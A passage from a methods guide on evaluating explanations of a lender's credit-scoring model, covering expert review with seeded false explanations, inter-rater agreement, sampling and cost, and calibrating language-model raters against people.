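2. Sample common cases, rare cases and cases the model got wrong.
3. Have each expert judge the case herself before she sees the model's decision.
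4. Show her the decision and the explanation.
5. Let her change the inputs and rerun the model.
6. Have her score the explanation on several separate questions.

### Experts and cases

Reviewers need expertise in the specific subject they are reviewing. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience to rate instructional videos. The narration of one biology video placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. All twelve accepted this as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. To review explanations of personal loan decisions, the lender should pick analysts who decide personal loans, not mortgage specialists or AI researchers. At least two of them should read the same explanations, so that the lender can measure how often they agree.

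The sample should include the model's mistakes. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), two physicians reviewed 70 explanations from a model that screens people for cognitive impairment by their speech. The researchers balanced the sample by diagnosis, age, sex and education but included only cases the model got right, so the physicians could not learn what the explanations look like when the model is wrong. A lender can find some of its model's mistakes among approved borrowers who later defaulted. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so the nearest substitute is a refused application that an analyst would have approved, which step 3 identifies.

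A small random sample would contain few rare cases or mistakes, so the lender should oversample them and correct for this afterwards. Suppose its analysts review 140 explanations and find that 21 describe the model incorrectly.

| Group | Share of all decisions (per cent) | Reviewed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 90 | 60 | 3 (5 per cent) |
| Rare cases | 8 | 40 | 10 (25 per cent) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 2 | 40 | 8 (20 per cent) |

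The raw rate is 21 out of 140, or 15 per cent. Weighting each group's rate by its share of decisions gives a much lower estimate:

0.90 × 5 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.02 × 20 = 6.9 per cent

The margin of error is about 5 points.

### Judging the case first

People who see someone else's answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a suggested number either before or after some background information, then made an estimate. When the suggestion came first, their estimates were on average 51 per cent as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68 per cent when it came last. The participants were not experts reviewing explanations, but recording a judgement before seeing anyone else's takes an expert only a minute or two.

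An interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) enforces this order. People reading X-rays of joints marked the signs of disease they could see, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. The interface showed the AI's result and heatmap only after these steps, and the readers could then change their diagnosis. The lender's analysts could likewise record their own decision, main reasons and confidence first.

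The lender should not treat these reasons as the correct account of what drove the model's output. Quite different factors may have driven it, and experts tend to favour explanations that match what they already believe.

### Rerunning the model

Before each rerun, the analyst writes down what the explanation implies, so that she can't reinterpret it after seeing the result. For Explanation A (the applicant missed a payment), she writes that a clean record would lead to approval, but the rerun returns a refusal.

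The lender can give every analyst the same few changes to try, so that their results are comparable. Each analyst can then add her own. At least one test should change two things at once. Otherwise the analysts could wrongly reject a true explanation, as the software agent might have done for the applicant in region R with an income of 30,000.

### The form

The analyst then answers four questions.

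| Quality | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | After one reading, could the applicant say what the explanation claims? | Yes, no or cannot judge, with any confusing words |
| Agreement with the model | For each change you tried, what did the explanation imply and what did the model decide? | Number of matches out of the number of tests |
| Agreement with the model | Did any change to something the explanation leaves out reverse the decision? | Yes or no, with the change |
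| Domain soundness | If the model really works this way, are these acceptable reasons for the decision? | Yes, no or cannot judge, with the grounds |

The answers about agreement come from the runs, not from the analyst's opinion. Without the condition in the last question, an analyst who has just found an explanation false might rate its reasons lower too.

An analyst can only guess what an applicant would understand, so the lender should also ask applicants whether the explanations are clear. Afolabi and colleagues likewise had five clinicians rate their language models' answers for logic, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and ten laypeople rate how easy each answer was to understand, act on and trust.

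The order of the questions can matter as well. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians compared pairs of explanations of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Without knowing which method had produced each explanation, they first judged which one showed better reasoning about clinical concepts and which was more useful for deciding what to do. The software locked those answers before the clinicians saw the analysis behind each explanation and judged which explanation was more faithful to its analysis. The lender could likewise lock the answer on clarity before the reruns begin.

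A single question, such as "Is this a good explanation?", would mix these qualities. An analyst who answers as a credit expert will accept Explanation A, which is sensible but false, and reject Explanation B (the address is in region R), which is true but gives a doubtful reason. The lender will then keep the false explanation and drop the one that exposes a problem with its model. A colleague who cares most about truth will reject A and accept B, so the two analysts would disagree about both explanations even though they would give identical answers on the longer form.

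An expert's overall verdict can also depend almost entirely on one conspicuous fact, such as whether the final answer is right. In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), engineers judged whether language models' solutions to engineering problems were soundly reasoned. The correctness of the final answer predicted their verdicts almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so the verdicts added little about the reasoning. The engineers' labels for individual steps were more informative, because they identified 178 wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

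*Evaluating Explainability* also recommends assessing plausibility and fidelity independently, and adds a question about relevance to the task. If a program estimates breast density, for example, its explanation should focus on the dense tissue. A lender whose applicants ask different questions could add a similar item on whether each explanation answers the applicant's question.

### Seeded explanations

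If the analysts reject few explanations, either the explanations are good or the analysts are missing faults. To find out which, the lender can mix deliberately false explanations, called seeded explanations, into the review and measure how many the analysts catch.

An engineer makes a seeded explanation by changing one detail in an explanation that has passed its tests. She might name the wrong factor, reverse the direction of an effect or move a threshold. She then runs the model to confirm that the new version is false. Some seeded explanations should sound sensible to a credit analyst, as Explanation A does, because experts are most likely to miss those.

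The lender should also plant omissions by deleting a factor that the explanation must mention to pass. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI reviewers check them. Together the reviewers caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but when a factor is missing, they have nothing on the page to question.

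Suppose an analyst catches 12 of 20 seeded explanations. Her detection rate is 60 per cent, and the Wilson interval used earlier for satisfaction ratings gives a 95 per cent range of about 39 to 78 per cent. She could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths of false explanations. Narrowing the range to about 10 points either side would take more than 90 seeded explanations.

The lender can use the detection rate to correct its estimate of how many real explanations are false:

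true rate = (rate found − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of true explanations that analysts wrongly reject. In the earlier example, the analysts marked about 7 per cent of explanations as false. If their false-alarm rate is 2 per cent and their detection rate is 60 per cent, the corrected figure is (7 − 2)/(60 − 2), or about 9 per cent. It would be about 14 per cent if the detection rate were 39 per cent, and about 7 per cent if the detection rate were 78 per cent.

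This correction assumes that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, but they may be harder. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a language model that answers questions from databases. The checks blocked 70 to 100 per cent of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7 per cent of the model's own wrong answers. If human reviewers also miss more real faults than planted ones, the corrected figure is still too low.

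Detection rates vary widely between reviews. Gull and colleagues had fifteen engineers check the templates that generate their problems and solutions, with four planted defects in each branch of engineering. Every engineer rejected all four in their own branch. Dong and colleagues showed raters an AI's scores for the videos, after changing some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters caught only 44 per cent of the false scores and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ones. Detection rose from 29 per cent for changes of two points to 55 per cent for changes of four.

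The tasks were very different, but the engineers probably succeeded partly because they had their own answers to check against. Each solved an example by hand before the software revealed the solution, and most types of defect changed the final answer. Across all the templates and defects, 45 of the hand-worked answers differed from the given solution, and 44 of those differences led to a rejection. The engineers also knew that the set contained planted defects, whereas the raters knew only that the AI could be wrong. An analyst who reruns the model has a comparable check, and the lender should tell her that some of the explanations contain planted defects, but not which ones.

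Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors after screening, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The lender should screen its planted errors in the same way. It should also remove every planted error before any explanation goes to an applicant.

### Measuring agreement between experts

Suppose two analysts each judge whether the reasons in 100 explanations are acceptable.

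| | Second analyst accepts | Second analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst accepts | 60 | 10 |
| First analyst rejects | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but they would often agree even if they answered at random. Each accepts 70 per cent and rejects 30 per cent, so by chance both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, a total of 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

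kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With 100 explanations, the 95 per cent interval here is about 0.34 to 0.71. The dermatologists who rated explanations in the skin cancer trials had kappas of only 0.42 and 0.37.

Kappa can be low even when experts agree about nearly everything. If both analysts accept 88 explanations, both reject 2 and each accepts 5 that the other rejects, they agree on 90 per cent. But each accepts 93 per cent, so chance agreement is 87 per cent and kappa is only 0.23. When three experts reviewed Gull and colleagues' templates, all three agreed on 27 of the 30 in electrical engineering, but kappa was only 0.365 because they rejected so few. The researchers therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one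 answer is very common. Over all the branches, AC1 was 0.914 and kappa was 0.589.

A high AC1 doesn't show that the experts can recognise a bad explanation. In the example with 90 per cent agreement, the two analysts rejected 12 explanations between them, but they agreed on only 2 of those. Seeded explanations would show whether either analyst was right.

Experts may also disagree because they use the scale differently. The four clinicians in the study by Yeo and colleagues had kappas of 0.04 for clinical reasoning, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none a tie. Yet on clinical reasoning, the majority preferred one method in 39 pairs and the other in 4, so their combined judgement could favour a method overall even though their verdicts on single pairs were unreliable.

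A low kappa can have other causes too:

- The question is ambiguous, so the experts are answering different ones.
- One expert lacks the knowledge to judge these cases.
- The field has no settled answer.
- The experts are tired or careless.

Asking each expert to judge a few explanations again, without seeing her earlier answers, helps identify carelessness. If she contradicts herself about as often as she contradicts a colleague, their disagreements are not evidence of a real difference of opinion.

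Averaging scores over more experts makes them more reliable. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the average of five clinicians' scores had a reliability of 0.49, where 1 is perfect. That implies a reliability of only about 0.16 for a single clinician, so a review by one expert would have revealed little about individual answers.

High agreement between reviewers does not prove that their judgments are accurate. Two analysts who judge Explanation A without rerunning the model will probably both mistakenly accept it.

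### Settling disagreements

How to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If two analysts disagree about whether an explanation matches the model, they should compare the changes they tried and run the model again rather than vote, because the model's output will show which of them is right. Disagreements about clarity should go to applicants. Only disagreements about domain soundness need another expert's opinion.

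Gull and colleagues had their experts write a reason for each of the 1,042 times they labelled a step incorrect. The experts later judged the 255 steps they had disagreed on, without seeing who had said what. The lender could have a third analyst read both analysts' arguments without names and decide. If the third analyst finds both positions reasonable, the lender should record the reason as disputed. It should calculate kappa from the original answers, since analysts will agree more after talking to each other.

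The person who settles disagreements should not see an AI's assessment before deciding. In the study by Dong and colleagues, a researcher who had read the AI's comments decided the correct scores. Measured against those scores, seeing the AI's comments reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points. When the researchers used only the experts' blind ratings as the standard instead, the reduction was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

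### What experts judged in three studies

The main study by Gull and colleagues is a good example to follow for detailed labelling. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each solved 60 engineering problems. Fifteen experts, three from each of five branches of engineering, labelled every step in the 300 solutions as correct, correct by another method, incorrect or not a claim. They also judged the intermediate results and the final answer. Kappa was 0.781 for steps and 0.966 for final answers. These values are much higher than in most reviews of explanations, probably because engineering calculations have definite answers.

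These experts judged only whether the solutions were correct engineering. A solution can be entirely correct even if the model reached its answer in another way, and nobody changed the problems to find out which steps the answers depended on. The study shows how to get consistent judgements of domain soundness, but the lender would also have to rerun its model with changed inputs to test whether the explanations match how the model reached its answers.

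Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared ratings given by 9 experts and 11 laypeople. The explanations were about credit and diabetes, but the experts were AI researchers and practitioners, not specialists in either subject. For each of 20 conversations, participants saw one reply from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI language model, and rated both from 1 to 5.

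| Quality | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups preferred the language model's replies on the first three qualities. The experts rated them clearly lower than the templates on factual correctness, while the laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly. The experts were most critical of replies based on SHAP attributions, which they rated at 2.35, against 4.55 for the templates. The language model had sometimes misread the direction of the bars in the charts. A single overall rating would have hidden this fault because the replies were fluent.

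Feustel and colleagues told the experts in their study to ignore their own knowledge and compare each reply only with the explanation data on the screen. This tests whether the prose reports the attributions correctly, but not whether the attributions describe the model or whether the reply is correct in the experts' field. Sokol and Vogt recommend checking the prose and the attributions separately, so the test is useful as long as it isn't treated as a test of the whole explanation.

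Individual ratings of factual correctness were also very inconsistent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.018 for the experts and 0.036 for the laypeople, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from only the three people in each group who agreed most. A technical fault prevented some participants from seeing the SHAP charts. The researchers suggest that short, paraphrased replies gave people little to check, and that yes-or-no questions might work better.

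A review can also measure whether explanations improve experts' decisions. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) asked three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer to approve, decline or escalate real past transactions, with 500 in each of seven conditions. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraud counted as a loss of three times the transaction's value, and declining a genuine purchase counted as 0.8 times its value.

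| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost (per cent) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and the model's risk score | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP attributions | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter attributions | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME attributions | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0 | 56.3 |
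| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 |

The risk score made the analysts faster. None of the three explanation methods significantly reduced the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations from these methods. They rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, but their decisions were about as good. A lender relying on such ratings would have concluded that the real explanations helped.

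An earlier study with the same analysts found that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with the actual rate of 15 per cent, and every error counted equally. The later result is more relevant to the retailer because the task was closer to the analysts' real work. But there were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions largely in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons.

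This study did not test whether the explanations agreed with the model or were sound in the domain. They could have described the fraud model accurately and still not told the analysts anything they needed. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical image models that compare a scan with typical examples, describes a similar result. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound scans. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding its explanations did not reduce the error significantly further. The survey recommends separate tests of whether an example drives the prediction, whether it has clinical meaning and whether it helps clinicians, since an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

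### Cost and the share of cases to review

The fraud analysts took about a minute per decision, but an analyst who records her own judgement, reruns the model and fills in the form will need longer. If each review takes ten minutes, two analysts who both review all 140 real explanations and 20 seeded ones will need about 53 hours in total. If the second analyst reviews only 50 of the 160, including all the seeded ones, the total falls to 35 hours, and the lender can still estimate kappa and both detection rates.

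The number of explanations to review depends mainly on how precise the result must be, and very little on how many the lender sends out. For a simple random sample, the number needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected share of faulty explanations and m is the acceptable margin of error. For a share of 10 per cent and a margin of 5 points, n is about 140. That is 14 per cent of 1,000 explanations but only 0.14 per cent of 100,000, so a fixed rule such as "review 5 per cent" would be too little for a small lender and wasteful for a large one.

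A small sample with no faults is weak evidence that faults are rare. If the analysts review n explanations and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 reviews, the rate could still be 5 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 reviews with no faults.

Beyond this random sample, the lender can send individual cases to an analyst before the explanation goes out. This is worthwhile if

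chance of a fault × detection rate × harm from the fault > cost of the review

If analysts detect 60 per cent of faults and the fault rates are those in the earlier example, reviewing a common case is worthwhile only when a fault would do at least 33 times as much harm as the review costs. For a rare case, the threshold is 7 times. The lender could therefore send analysts most rare cases with large loans, but only the random sample of routine ones.

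Reruns cost much less than an analyst's time, so software can run the standard tests on every explanation and pass the failures to an engineer. Analysts can then focus on what the software cannot judge, such as whether the reasons are acceptable and which further changes are worth trying. The random sample should still include explanations that passed the standard tests, because those tests may have missed the inputs where the explanation fails. The lender needs a fresh sample whenever it retrains its model, because explanations that were true of the old model may no longer be true.

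## Using language models in place of users and experts

Two analysts would need about 53 hours to review 160 explanations, and the lender would need them again whenever it retrained its model. Language models can do similar work much faster. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) collected almost nine million ratings of explanations from 14 language models and about 10,000 from 216 people. A language model can rate an explanation, play a user who has to act on it, or use it to predict the explained model's output.

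### Three jobs and their prompts

A rater reads an explanation and scores it. The lender could use this prompt:

> You earn 40,000, have missed one payment and live in region R. A lender refused you a loan and sent you this explanation: [explanation]. How far do you agree that it tells you what you would need to change? Answer from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) and give a one-sentence reason.

The language model's score estimates how an applicant would answer a satisfaction questionnaire. If the prompt instead asked whether the reasons were acceptable grounds for refusing credit, the score would estimate an analyst's view of their domain soundness.

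A simulated user has to make a decision with the explanation's help:

> You know little about statistics. [The same facts and explanation.] Next year the missed payment will drop off your record, but your income and address will stay the same. Will the lender approve you then? Answer yes or no, and rate your confidence from 1 to 5.

The right answer is no, because the application would score 4. The lender can run the prompt with and without the explanation to test whether the explanation improves the simulated user's decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of this kind, which told the language model that it had only a basic grasp of machine learning.

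A predictor does the same task as a person in a counterfactual prediction test:

> A lender's model refused the first application below. An explanation of the refusal follows. Predict what the same model will decide about the second application, even if you think that decision would be wrong.

The lender checks the predictions against its model and calculates the gain as it would for people. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a similar prompt, with the same warning to predict the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question. *ConSim* (2025) uses a language model for forward simulation instead.

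Explanations may improve a language model's predictions much more than a person's. In Hong and Roth's study, the 28 participants improved by only 2 percentage points. On the same kind of task, GPT-3.5 improved by about 31 points on average and the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to answer. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 48 to 81 per cent, mainly because it attempted 91 per cent of the questions instead of 57. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84 to 88 per cent. A language model's predictions also matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses.

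### Biases of machine raters

Language models tend to give longer text higher ratings. In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, the correlation between an explanation's word count and its rating was 0.51 for language models and 0.46 for people. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read. A lender that wants short, plain letters should therefore compare explanations of similar length.

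When a language model compares two explanations, the order they appear in can affect its choice. The lender can run each comparison once in each order and record a tie if the verdict changes. Language models also tend to favour text by models from their own family, so the model that rates the explanations should come from a different family than the model that writes them.

Language models are also weak at checking numbers. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues in which language models reproduced people's broad conclusions about explanations but were less reliable at verifying figures. For example, "An income of 59,000 would have got you the loan" reads as well as the true version with 60,000, but at 59,000 the application would score 4.8 and fail. Ordinary code should check such claims.

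Some language models are also inconsistent. Wardatzky and colleagues repeated each rating five times with a little randomness, and eight of the 14 models gave identical answers in fewer than half of the cases. The wording of an explanation also affected ratings of things other than the explanation. DeepSeek's average rating of the recommended films' quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on which version of the explanation it read, even though the films were the same. The wording might likewise affect a language model's rating of whether a lender's reasons are sound.

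### Well-written explanations that did not help

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether explanations that earn high ratings also help readers. They trained a model to forecast a French household's electricity use one week ahead from its use over the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 forecasts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned the SHAP attributions into a short plain-language explanation. The team used a set-up that had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for text quality in their earlier work.

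The readers were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and each read both models' explanations. They made 2,730 judgements in five tasks:

- **Error size:** say whether the forecast was wrong by less than 5 per cent, 5 to 15, 15 to 30, or more.
- **Control:** do the same task with the right explanation, an explanation of another week's forecast, or none.
- **Changed inputs:** predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if its three most important inputs changed.
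- **Learning:** study five past forecasts, with or without explanations, then judge the error size of a new forecast that has no explanation.
- **Reliability:** say whether a forecast is reliable, when some forecasts rest on abnormal inputs.

The table compares the readers' results with and without the explanations.

| Task | Accuracy without (per cent) | Accuracy with (per cent) | Confidence without (out of 5) | Confidence with (out of 5) |
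|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error size | 41.7 | 39.2 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Control | 45.0 | 47.9 | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Changed inputs | 53.3 | 57.9 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Learning | 36.4 | 40.5 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Reliability, normal inputs | 95.0 | 98.3 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Reliability, abnormal inputs | 30.0 | 15.0 | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but the margins of error were too wide to conclude that they were useless. For changed inputs, the results are compatible with anything from a 21 per cent fall in the odds of a correct answer to more than a doubling.

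The error-size task was also a poor test of an explanation, because an account of why the model made a forecast need not show how wrong the forecast was. A reader who always answered "5 to 15 per cent" would have been right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48 per cent, which beats the language models' score in every version of that task. The readers also had the attributions in every row of the table, so the study tested only what the prose added to the numbers. Someone who cannot read a SHAP chart might gain more from prose.

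The control was meant to test whether an explanation's content or merely its presence made readers more confident. The mismatched explanations gave specific figures, but about the wrong week. Readers who saw them had an average confidence of 3.90 and an accuracy of 45.8 per cent. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence. That is plausible, but the rise from mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between matching and mismatched explanations was not significant either.

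The researchers created abnormal inputs by replacing the household's recent consumption with extreme values, very low in the cold months and very high in the warm ones. They then reran the forecasting model and had new explanations written. With these explanations, the readers noticed only half as many of the unreliable forecasts, which was the clearest effect and a harmful one. Nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which noticed 29 per cent of them instead of 55, because GPT-4o noticed almost none either way.

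The new explanations described the attributions accurately but made strange inputs sound normal. The lender could have the same problem if a typing error gave an applicant an income of 4 million. The explanation "Your high income raised your score" would be true of the model but hide the mistake. Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation.

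These results describe two language models, both now well behind the best available, rather than people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily swayed by fluent text, but did not test this. In the Social Security experiment, however, useful explanations reduced people's errors compared with empty ones.

### Comparing machine raters with the public

Wardatzky and colleagues compared language models with people. Their system recommended films by following links in a network, for example from a film the user had watched to its genre and then to another film in that genre. A language model wrote 18 versions of the explanation for each of 989 recommendations, which differed in the information the model was given, such as the path the system had followed or the user's viewing history. The 14 language-model raters scored every explanation on six statements, and the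 216 human participants scored 100 explanations from five of the versions.

| What the writer knew | People's average | Language models' average |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is a layperson and the aim is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The reader is a layperson, plus the viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path the system had followed | 3.12 | 2.61 |

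People and language models both gave the lowest rating to the only version based on how the system had reached its recommendation. People's favourite came from a writer that knew nothing about the user or the path and so had to invent its reasons. The lowest-rated version was also the shortest, at about 28 words, so the general preference for longer text may explain part of its low score. But a developer who used either group's ratings to choose a version would have rejected the one most likely to describe the system accurately.

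People and language models differed most in rating the statement that an explanation would help the reader notice a wrong recommendation. People gave it an average of 3.78, their highest for any statement, while the language models' average was below 3. People who rated an explanation highly on other statements tended to agree with this one too, but the language models' ratings of it were unrelated to their other ratings.

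People hardly agreed with one another on individual explanations (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.04 and 0.11), so no rater could have matched them all. Larger language models generally came closer to people's ratings, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast came closest. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using models with at least 120 billion parameters as raters, and suggest using them to pick a few versions for people to test. Given the result for the true version, the lender should run its own model to identify and discard false explanations before the raters pick any.

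### Comparing machine raters with experts

How closely language models agree with experts depends on the question. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) studied replies that offer emotional support. Claude and Qwen models had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two clinically trained experts, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for lay raters. But *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement, with kappas of 0.2 to 0.4, between language models and a lawyer who judged explanations of predicted court rulings. Those figures were unreliable because the study used only 30 documents.

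Language models seem better suited to narrow questions. In *RouterInterp* (2026), a language model labelled 150 examples yes or no and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people and language models assess explanations of mechanisms inside neural networks. Agreement between the people and the models was only 0.48 (kappa) on whether a plan for testing the explanation was sound, and the human raters also agreed less with each other on that question.

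How well a language model agrees with people depends on who they are as well as on the question. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. The crowd workers agreed well with one another, so careless answers do not explain the difference. Using a model 64 times larger improved agreement with the experts but not with the crowd workers. The experts had also seen each other's first scores before giving their final ones, so training may not be the only reason the groups differed.

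Newer language models show a similar pattern. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with experts much more than crowd workers did on three qualities of a summary. On the fourth, fluency, both models agreed with experts less than expected by chance. Averaging all four results would have hidden this failure.

### Calibrating a machine rater

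Before relying on a language model's ratings, the lender should compare them with people's:

1. Choose the people the language model will stand in for: refused applicants for clarity, and credit analysts for domain soundness.
2. Draw a random sample of about 200 explanations. Add some deliberately confusing or unsound ones, and analyse those separately.
3. Have the people and the language model answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers.
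4. For each question, compare the language model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.
5. Use the language model only for questions on which it comes close enough, by a standard set in advance.

The deliberately poor explanations are needed because agreement is hard to measure when nearly every score is high. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had this problem when it compared a language model's scores with those of 16 experts. The study also shows why the lender should compare average scores. On one quality, the model and the experts ranked the answers similarly (a correlation of 0.70), but the model's average score was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59. The lender needs to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the rater, the prompt or the style of its explanations.

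Calibrating a language model's ratings against people's ratings does not qualify it to judge whether an explanation agrees with the explained model. Like the applicant, it could not tell the two lenders described earlier apart, and if its ratings matched applicants' ratings perfectly, it would share their mistakes. A predictor's score does carry information about the explained model, as do the findings of an agent that tests its own claims, because both methods involve running that model.

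For questions that pass, the lender can use the human answers to correct the language model's:

corrected rate = model's rate on all explanations + (people's rate in the sample − model's rate in the sample)

Suppose the language model calls 90 per cent of 10,000 explanations clear. In the sample of 200, it calls 88 per cent clear and applicants call 80 per cent clear. The corrected rate is 90 + (80 − 88), or 82 per cent. The margin of error is about

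1.96 × √((d − b²)/n)

where d is the share of the sample on which the two disagree, b is the difference between their rates and n is the sample size. If they disagree on 16 of the 200 explanations, the margin is 3.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the applicants' answers alone. If they disagree on 60, with the same two rates, the margin grows to 7.5 points, and the lender would do better to ignore the language model and use the 200 human answers.

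## Combining the results and deciding what to change

For each explanation, the lender can find out whether applicants understand it, whether it agrees with the model, and whether credit analysts accept its reasons. These results often conflict, so the lender needs a rule for deciding whether to change the explanation's wording, its claims, or the model.

### Sorting explanations by who accepts them

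In *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)*, Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022) proposed a rule based on whether a novice and a domain expert each agree with the same counterfactual explanation.

| Novice | Expert | Name of the case | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Generalized | The system records a positive score |
| Disagrees | Agrees | Specialized | The novice gets help with the terms and facts |
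| Agrees | Disagrees | Invalid | The expert vetoes the explanation and the system revises it |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | False | The system records a negative score and developers examine the explanation method |

The expert's veto is a good idea. It stops the lender from releasing an explanation just because applicants like it. The scheme also keeps explanations whose only fault is being too technical for a novice. Suffian and his co-authors recognise that an expert may object because the model is wrong rather than the explanation. They also let users who disagree change the model's inputs and watch the output, which could show whether the explanation is true. But the four cases depend only on whether people agree in the end.

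The scheme goes wrong when it treats an expert's agreement as evidence of "higher fidelity". The applicant and the analyst would probably both accept Explanation A (the applicant missed a payment), so the scheme would classify it as generalized even though it doesn't describe the model correctly. Both might reject Explanation B (the applicant's address is in region R), which does describe the model correctly, and the scheme would then classify it as false. To avoid these mistakes, the analyst would have to rerun the model. Showing the analyst a faithfulness score might not be enough, since the doctors in Han and colleagues' study largely followed their own view of the highlights.

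The 2022 paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) did not test the four cases either. In that study, seventy people completed a game in which they chose plants to feed an alien, and those who received counterfactuals did better than those who did not. Everyone was a novice in this invented world, so there was no expert to use the veto.

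### A decision table

A better rule uses clarity, agreement with the model and domain soundness separately.

| Clear | Agrees with the model | Sound reasons | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reword, then test agreement again |
| Yes | Yes | No | Repair the model |
| No | Yes | No | Reword the explanation and repair the model |
| Yes or no | No | Not yet relevant | Regenerate |
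| Yes or no | Still no after the last permitted attempt | Not yet relevant | Withhold and say why |

Soundness doesn't matter yet when agreement fails, because the analyst would be judging reasons the model doesn't use. The developers might then fix a nonexistent fault because she objected to those reasons, or she might miss a real fault because she approved of them.

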